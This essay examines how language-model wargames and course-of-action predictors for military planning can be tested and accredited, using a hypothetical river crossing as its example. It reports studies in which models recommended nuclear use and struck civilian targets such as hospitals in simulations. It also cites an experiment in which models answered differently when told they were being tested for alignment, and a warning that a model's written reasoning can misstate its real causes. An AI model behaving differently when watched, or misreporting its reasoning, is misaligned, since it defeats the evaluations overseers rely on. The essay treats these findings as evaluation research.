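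They then compared all 190 possible pairs of answers. A smaller language model converts every word or word fragment into a list of numbers that represents its meaning in context. Software matches each fragment in one answer with the most similar fragment in the other, and combines the matches into a similarity score. The score is 1 for identical texts and close to 0 for unrelated ones, so

inconsistency = average of (1 − similarity) over the 190 pairs

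To interpret the scores, the researchers deliberately altered other texts. The average inconsistency was 0.08 when they replaced words with synonyms, 0.17 when they rearranged sentences, and 0.37 when they changed the meaning but kept the wording as similar as possible. They treated a score of 0.25 or more as a sign of at least some difference in meaning, and found that all five models' answers were inconsistent by that standard.

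Turning down the randomness made the advice more consistent, but not completely. With the randomness off, prompts that differed only in wording still produced different advice, though the advice varied much less than when an identical prompt was repeated at the normal setting. The paper's summary makes rewording sound more important than this result does.

The measure doesn't separate important differences from minor ones. One pair of answers from GPT-4 had an inconsistency of 0.73, although both recommended diplomacy through the United Nations. One also advised withdrawing a destroyer for repairs, and the other advised spending $200 million on automated defences. The orders "cross at South under smoke" and "cross at North under smoke" would probably score as similar because they share nearly every word, even though the brigade would cross at different places.

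Menu choices avoid this problem. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, with the options in random order. All five answers agreed for 43 per cent of the escalation prompts, ranging from 25 per cent for DeepSeek to 72 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On 24 per cent of prompts, the same model recommended both nuclear and non-nuclear options across its five answers. Gemini, the most consistent model, also recommended nuclear use most often. DeepSeek was one of the two models that most often chose nuclear options, but 78 per cent of its nuclear answers came from prompts on which it also gave non-nuclear ones. A staff that asked DeepSeek a question only once could easily mistake a chance answer for one it would give consistently.

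### Which targets models choose

A model's advice can also be unlawful even if it doesn't lead to nuclear war. To study this, Drinkall (2025) adapted Rivera and colleagues' software in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*. In each game, one model played six nations in an air conflict lasting 14 turns. Each nation could take three actions per turn from a list of 30. The list included five strikes on military targets, five on targets with both military and civilian uses, such as bridges, and five on civilian targets, such as a hospital or a refugee camp. International humanitarian law prohibits deliberate attacks on civilian targets.

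Drinkall ran 30 games each with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1. All three models attacked civilian targets, in 17 to 67 per cent of their games. LLaMA averaged 3.47 such attacks per game, GPT-4o 1.50 and Gemini 0.90, but only the difference between LLaMA and Gemini was statistically reliable. Moving the conflict between the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East made no detectable difference.

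A game allowed up to 252 actions, and random choices would have produced about 42 attacks on civilian targets. Even LLaMA therefore avoided these targets most of the time, but a military lawyer would consider a single deliberate attack on a hospital unacceptable.

Drinkall also gave each civilian or dual-use target a casualty value, based on the average deaths in three real attacks. A bridge counts as 5 and a hospital as 210. The average value of the targets the models chose rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. The models may have become more tolerant of civilian deaths as the fighting went on, but switching just one strike in 18 from a bridge to a hospital would raise the average by about the same amount.

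The list of options also affects this result, because a lawful staff would not offer a refugee camp as a target. The models sometimes accepted an unlawful option, but the experiment can't show how often they would propose one themselves. To test a predictor that writes its own plans, testers should describe the area, leave such targets off the list, and count how often the model picks them anyway.

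### What a game without people can validate

League and Dawson accept Panda and Reddie's point that games without people reveal more about the models than about human leaders. They think such games are worth running anyway, because AI will increasingly help people make decisions. A staff that plans to use a particular model as an adviser needs to know how that model behaves.

A set of games can support a claim such as "this version of the model, with these instructions and rules, deliberately used a nuclear weapon in 6 of 50 games". Other researchers can check the claim by running the same games. It may not hold if the developer updates the model or someone rewrites Red's goal.

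A forecast of a real crisis also requires evidence that leaders would make the same choices as the model, and that their actions would have the same consequences as under the simulation's rules. Records of past crises, like those used in *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances*, may provide this evidence for pressure and limited force, but not for nuclear war between two nuclear powers, which has never happened.

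Suppose a COA predictor gives a 12 per cent chance that Red will use a tactical nuclear weapon if Blue crosses at South, because the simulated Red did so in 6 of 50 games. The staff then changes Red's instructions from "hold the river at any cost" to "keep the army intact" and runs another 50 games. If Red uses no nuclear weapon in those games, the 12 per cent came largely from an instruction that someone on Blue's side wrote. The commander should see that instruction next to the forecast, along with any evidence that it describes what Red's leaders want.

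## Deciding whether a predictor is fit for a stated use

A commander who sees Red's instructions next to the 12 per cent figure knows where it came from, but the official who accredits the predictor must still decide whether the staff may use the figure. The tests may have produced a Brier score, a noise floor and a red team's report, and no formula combines these into a single score. The official can allow a use, limit it or refuse it.

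How much evidence to ask for depends on the use. In the 2026 academic year, a few US Army War College seminars tried using language models to speed up adjudication in tabletop exercises (War Room, 2026). An instructor can correct a bad ruling there, and the students may learn from it. Using the same model to rule on the South crossing the night before the operation requires much stronger evidence. Wargamers writing in Defense One (2025) also said that the risks of using AI in games vary in scope and severity.

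### Claims and what would defeat them

A safety case is a report that argues, with evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given operational context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) says that aviation and nuclear power already use them. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) notes that safety cases for advanced AI often focus on catastrophic risks. But a COA predictor can also get people killed through an ordinary error, such as a mistake about a bridge.

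The case for a stated use starts with a claim that could prove false. For example, the claim might be that, on roads the brigade has surveyed, version 3 forecasts an unopposed column's arrival at the river to within 15 minutes nine times in ten. "The predictor helps planners" is too vague to test. The evidence is a record of forecasts and actual arrival times. The argument is that this record supports the claim because the test columns used the same vehicles and similar roads, the predictor had no access to the arrival times, and a battalion that is 15 minutes late can still catch its boats.

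A defeater is a fact that would invalidate the safety case. Some defeaters contradict the claim directly, such as three columns arriving an hour late. Others leave the test results intact but mean that they no longer support the claim, for example if all the test marches took place in dry weather. Chupilkin's experiment, in which models rated war differently when told that they were being tested for alignment, suggests another defeater, which is that a predictor that can tell a test from an operation may behave differently in the two. Whoever writes a safety case should list the defeaters they looked for, and someone else should look for more. The safety researcher Heidy Khlaaf, quoted by the AI Now Institute, says independent assessment has always been a core requirement for military and safety-critical systems.

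### Five ways a game run by language models can fail

In 2026 the AI researchers Glenn Matlin and Mark Riedl argued that no game run with language models should inform planning without a safety case. In *Shall We Play a Game?* (Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier review of 100 studies of AI in wargames, they and eight co-authors expected language models to surpass human experts at strategic planning one day, so they are not sceptics about the technology. Matlin and Riedl name five failures, all of which could occur at the river.

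Decision laundering would be presenting a choice that people have already made as the machine's finding. Suppose a brigade commander prefers course of action South. The staff rewords the question until the software's output favours South, then writes in the order that the analysis favoured it. This shifts responsibility for the commander's choice to the software.

Adjudication opacity means that nobody can establish why a move succeeded. The model's stated explanation may be that smoke hid the boats, when something else in the prompt produced the ruling. Matlin and colleagues had already warned that a model's written reasoning can misstate what caused its decision.

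Role collapse occurs when roles that should be independent merge. One model playing Blue, Red and the umpire may let Red act on a plan that only Blue should know, or make all three equally cautious. Escalation through adjudication is easier to miss because it doesn't show up in the players' choices. Both players may act with restraint, but the umpire rules that Red's government mistakes Blue's smoke for a chemical attack, and the crisis escalates even though neither player chose to escalate it.

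The last, failure of strategic imagination, is the omission of a possible course of action. If Red could open a dam upstream but the model never proposes it, the record will look complete even after a thousand games.

### Can benchmarks be enough?

Matlin and Riedl think benchmarks cannot settle whether such a game is fit to inform planning. The review by Matlin and colleagues partly supports this view. It found no standard way to measure how well an AI performs over long tasks that also involve people. AI judges make systematic errors, and trials with human experts are expensive. *On Large Language Models in National Security Applications* (2024) adds that no textbook contains the right answers to strategic planning problems.

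A benchmark could measure several of the five failures. A tester can check for role collapse by putting a false detail in Blue's private orders and seeing whether Red reacts to it. The tester can check for escalation through adjudication by holding the players' moves fixed and counting how often the umpire raises the level of violence. But decision laundering happens in the headquarters, so no test of the model alone would detect it. A benchmark for imagination can count only the missing options that its designers thought of.

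Designers of planning benchmarks make modest claims about them. *AdvPlan-Bench* (2026), which uses 150 synthetic cases, warns against reading its metrics as evidence of operational usefulness. Vidra and colleagues acknowledge that their scores could reward plans that experts would reject. *MA-Bench* (2026) covers operational planning, and its scenarios, rubrics, scoring code and verdicts are public, so outsiders can at least inspect the scoring.

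Matlin and Riedl are therefore probably right that a good score isn't enough to show that a predictor is fit for use. But an official can reject a predictor for a bad score without reading a safety case, for example if it sends tanks over a bridge rated for light vehicles in ten of 50 test plans. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* recommends benchmarks partly to screen out weak systems before the military buys them. CSIS's *The Pentagon's AI Problem Isn't Algorithms, It's Evaluation* goes further and calls the lack of proper evaluation and benchmarking the core problem in the Pentagon's rapid adoption of AI.

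A safety case is a persuasive document, often written by the seller, so it could also give a bad predictor the same false appearance of validity that wargamers fear in a bad game. Requiring a safety case should not mean that every game needs a long report. One page would be enough when a model predicts a fuel shortage and the supply officer checks the prediction by adding up the stocks.

### The river crossing, claim by claim

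The predictor's forecast for South combines several claims, and the official should judge each separately. The table sets out a test plan with invented thresholds. A real staff would base them on the consequences of an error.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Threshold | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| March times: unopposed columns arrive within 15 minutes of the forecast | Forecasts recorded before marches in several exercises | At least 90 per cent correct, with 95 per cent confidence | The staff's movement tables |
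| Losses: a range for each plan, and which plan loses more | Firing trials and pairs of instrumented crossings | Ranges stated at 80 per cent hold about that often, and the order is usually right | High and low estimates from gunners and engineers |
| Enemy reaction: an 80 per cent chance that Red's tanks stay at North | Choices by independent red cells and foreign officers, recorded after the forecast | A better Brier score than a simple rule based on doctrine | Separate results for each reaction |
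| Political consequences: a 12 per cent chance of nuclear use | Outcomes of many comparable crises | None that anyone could now meet | Political advisers and higher headquarters |

For march times, a predictor would meet the threshold if it missed on no more than two of 61 columns. A predictor that was right only 90 per cent of the time would do that well in about one test in twenty. The columns should come from several exercises, because those on the road the same night face the same mud and traffic jams. If the predictor misses twice, the official allows the use, but only for unopposed marches on surveyed roads. Once Red starts shelling the road, the staff goes back to its own estimates.

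The testers check the loss forecasts on 20 pairs of crossings. The predictor's 80 per cent ranges contain the recorded losses in 27 of the 40 crossings. A predictor with accurate ranges would do that badly only about 4 per cent of the time, so these ranges are probably too narrow. But the predictor correctly identifies the crossing with higher losses in 17 of the 20 pairs, and guessing would do that well about once in 800 attempts. The official allows planners to use the predictor to rank crossings by expected losses, but not to give the commander a casualty figure.

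Even that limited approval needs an argument that the ranking would be the same under real fire, since the exercise recorded simulated hits. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a review of AI systems that predict the effects of actions, recommends checking whether differences between simulated and real outcomes change the ranking of the options. For instance, if smoke blocks the exercise lasers more at North than at South, the ranking could be wrong even though both sets of losses look reasonable.

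On the enemy's reaction, the predictor scores 0.17, while a rule that always gives the tanks an 80 per cent chance of staying scores 0.16. The official refuses the predictor's estimate. This also rules out the headline forecast of 70 per cent for South, because that figure depends on the estimate. If exercises support the two conditional figures, the staff can still report an 80 per cent chance of success if the tanks stay and 30 per cent if they come south. Take North's chance of success as 58 per cent, the earlier figure against the actual commander, and call the chance that the tanks stay *q*. South is better when

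0.8*q* + 0.3(1 − *q*) > 0.58, which means *q* > 0.56

The commander now only has to judge whether the tanks are clearly more than 56 per cent likely to stay. An intelligence officer who thinks the chance is 80 per cent can recommend South with some room for error. One who thinks the chance is about 50 per cent should prefer North, or send scouts to find out more.

The official refuses to let the predictor be used for the political forecast because there are too few cases to test it. To show with 95 per cent confidence that such crossings lead to nuclear use less than once in a hundred times, a tester would need 299 comparable crossings without a nuclear strike. Wars between nuclear powers have provided far fewer. The staff should keep the row on its worksheet and mark it "unknown, refer to division", because deleting it would look like a finding that there was no risk.

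### The officer reading the forecast

These verdicts assume that officers respect the limits. In 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq, killing three aircrew. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) attributes this partly to a largely automatic mode in which crews learned to trust the system's output. When the system's assumptions failed, the crews had no way to question that output. The Patriot did a much narrower job than a COA predictor and had been tested for decades.

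Two accidents don't show how often people trust automated advice too much, and there is little direct evidence from planning staffs. Wilcox and Metcalf saw a team defend Donovan's unworkable plan, and they call the effect of these tools on human judgement "unexplored". In Price and colleagues' experiment, even credible advice did not improve the results.

Showing uncertainty sounds like an obvious remedy, but it could make decisions worse. Imagine a predictor that picks the better crossing 80 per cent of the time. Given a bare recommendation, officers follow it in 90 per cent of the cases where it is right and 60 per cent of those where it is wrong. They choose the better crossing in

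0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 80 per cent of cases

Now the screen adds a wide range around every forecast, and the officers follow right and wrong advice 20 points less often. Over-trust has fallen, but they choose well in only

0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 68 per cent of cases

The display helps if it leads officers to doubt the forecasts that are more likely to be wrong. To do that, it must show wider ranges where the predictor is wrong more often, and testers can check whether it does before any officer sees it.

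Offering several plans has a similar weakness. The officer can compare them, but one model may repeat the same mistake about Red's artillery in all of them, or pad the list with throwaway options, as staffs already do. A trial could measure how much either method helps. Officers would each solve 20 crossing problems under time pressure, with errors planted in five of the forecasts. Some would see a single recommendation, some a range and some three plans. The testers would separately count how often each group accepted good and bad advice.

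Human approval is also a weak safeguard when reviewers have too much to approve. The investigative outlet +972 Magazine reported that reviewers spent about 20 seconds on each person flagged by Lavender, an Israeli system for identifying suspected militants. The Israeli military disputes parts of the report. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes narrowing an AI system's scope or requiring a second person's approval when the system refers too many decisions to people. It also proposes recording each approval under a named person, which might discourage decision laundering. It acknowledges that no such design can guarantee that reviewers pay careful attention.

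### Adoption in 30 days

American policy calls for adopting models much faster than a test plan like this would allow. The *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, dated 9 January 2026, requires the department to adopt frontier models within 30 days of their release, Kane and Chaudhry report. It also created a board that can waive rules on testing, contracting and hiring unless they are written into law. National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, signed on 5 June, repeated the deadline. One of the memorandum's four pillars is assurance, meaning that systems should be reliable, controllable and compliant with the law. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the memorandum neither makes an office responsible for assurance nor directs money to it.

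The best-known use so far is in targeting. During Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran, US Central Command used Anthropic's Claude through Palantir's Maven Smart System to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. *Testing the Limits* (Dorsey, 2026) describes such tools as helping to select, identify, prioritise and validate targets. This involves questions about the present, such as whether a building holds a missile launcher, and analysts may be able to check the answers. A COA predictor would instead have to forecast how Iran would respond to the building's destruction. Even if every target had been correct, that would be little evidence that the same model could predict the course of the campaign.

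The case for adopting predictors quickly is serious. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* argues that adoption will decide whether the American or the Chinese military wins the AI race, and rejects the idea that fast adoption and responsible use are opposites. Delay also has a downside in the river case, where the alternative to a predictor may be a hurried wargame or none. And units have to use a predictor to build up a record of its forecasts, though this supports limited use with good logs more than immediate use for everything.

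Kane and Chaudhry agree that many of the old barriers needed to be removed, but they say evaluation hasn't kept up. The defence secretary cut the staff of the Pentagon's operational testing office roughly in half in May 2025, and the office has since dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list. The Pentagon relies heavily on benchmarks that vendors supply. Congress authorised a testing sandbox, an evaluation team and a committee to oversee AI, but by August 2026 the Pentagon had missed the deadlines for all three. In the latest public test results, from 2024, Maven identified objects correctly 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. War on the Rocks (2025) had warned that cutting human testers before automated tools were reliable could leave the military without human testers or reliable tools.

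The Maven figures are old and concern identification, so they don't measure how well current models forecast. Chaudhry also works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, and classified tests may exist that outsiders can't see. But secret tests wouldn't resolve the complaint about missed deadlines. Kane and Chaudhry's main remedy, which is sensible, is to speed up the security check, which tests whether software endangers the network, and keep a separate check of whether it does what the vendor says. This could be compatible with the 30-day target, because a staff could receive a new model within a month for summarising orders and wait longer for permission to use its forecasts.

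The Air Force's plans for wargames will need similar distinctions. In November 2025 it asked companies for systems in which AI agents would represent "every entity" in a game. A year later Eliahu Niewood, who directs the Air Force's studies and analysis, said the service planned to use the same tools for Blue and Red, Losey reports. Niewood also suggested building personas of commanders to simulate the fog of war, and acknowledged that adversaries may think differently. Using the same tools for both sides risks role collapse unless someone shows that the two sides reason differently.

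Frontlines of Rasputitsa, a project of NATO's Joint Warfare Centre described in the centre's *From Strategy to Code*, evaluates language models in a structured wargame on four separate jobs: applying the rules, helping players, running a faction and writing scenarios. One purpose is to establish what must be in place before the centre uses AI in its own training and planning. Testing each job separately lets the centre accept a model for writing scenarios but reject it for applying the rules, which would be harder with a single overall score.

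### When the model changes

A safety case covers only the system the testers examined. *Institutional Red-Teaming* (2026), which tested seven versions of language models in a simple game, requires re-certification because newer versions may behave differently. A revised prompt, a new artillery table or a different search index can also change a COA predictor's forecasts.

The language of the prompt can also change what a model recommends. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Claude Sonnet recommended a strike in 93 per cent of runs of some contested scenarios when the prompt was in English, and in 17 per cent when it was in Japanese. Telling the model to reason in Japanese while leaving the prompt in English cut the rate to 37 per cent. Five other models showed no such effect, but they recommended a strike in nearly every condition. A multinational headquarters that tested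 its predictor in English would need to test it again before officers used it in Polish or Turkish.

The first step after an update is to run the old and new versions several times on the same stored cases, which the developer must never have seen. Some answers will change by chance, so the testers compare the changes with the old version's noise floor (how much its answers vary between runs). They also check which cases changed. A new version that corrects eight wrong rankings and introduces five is better overall, but if all five are night crossings, the brigade shouldn't use it for the South crossing. Kane and Chaudhry would also repeat the tests for invented facts and for hidden instructions planted in documents, and measure how carefully officers check the output at operational speed.

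Small changes can also accumulate. If a new version can pass while being two percentage points less accurate than the last, five updates could lower accuracy by ten points without any of them failing. Testers should compare every new version with the first approved version. *Towards Safe World Models* notes that benchmarks rarely test a series of updates, or whether a repaired fault stays repaired. Until the new version passes, the staff should keep using the old one, so the contract must forbid the vendor to withdraw it.

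In wartime there may be no time to send the software back to a central laboratory. The Pentagon's first AI chief suggested, in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*, that specially qualified people might test AI within units. A tester with the brigade could rerun the 61 stored marches in an hour and, if the new version passes, restore its march times to the worksheet before the columns set off. Collecting new choices from foreign officers would have to wait for the next exercise, and until then the commander would still have to judge whether Red's tanks will stay at North.
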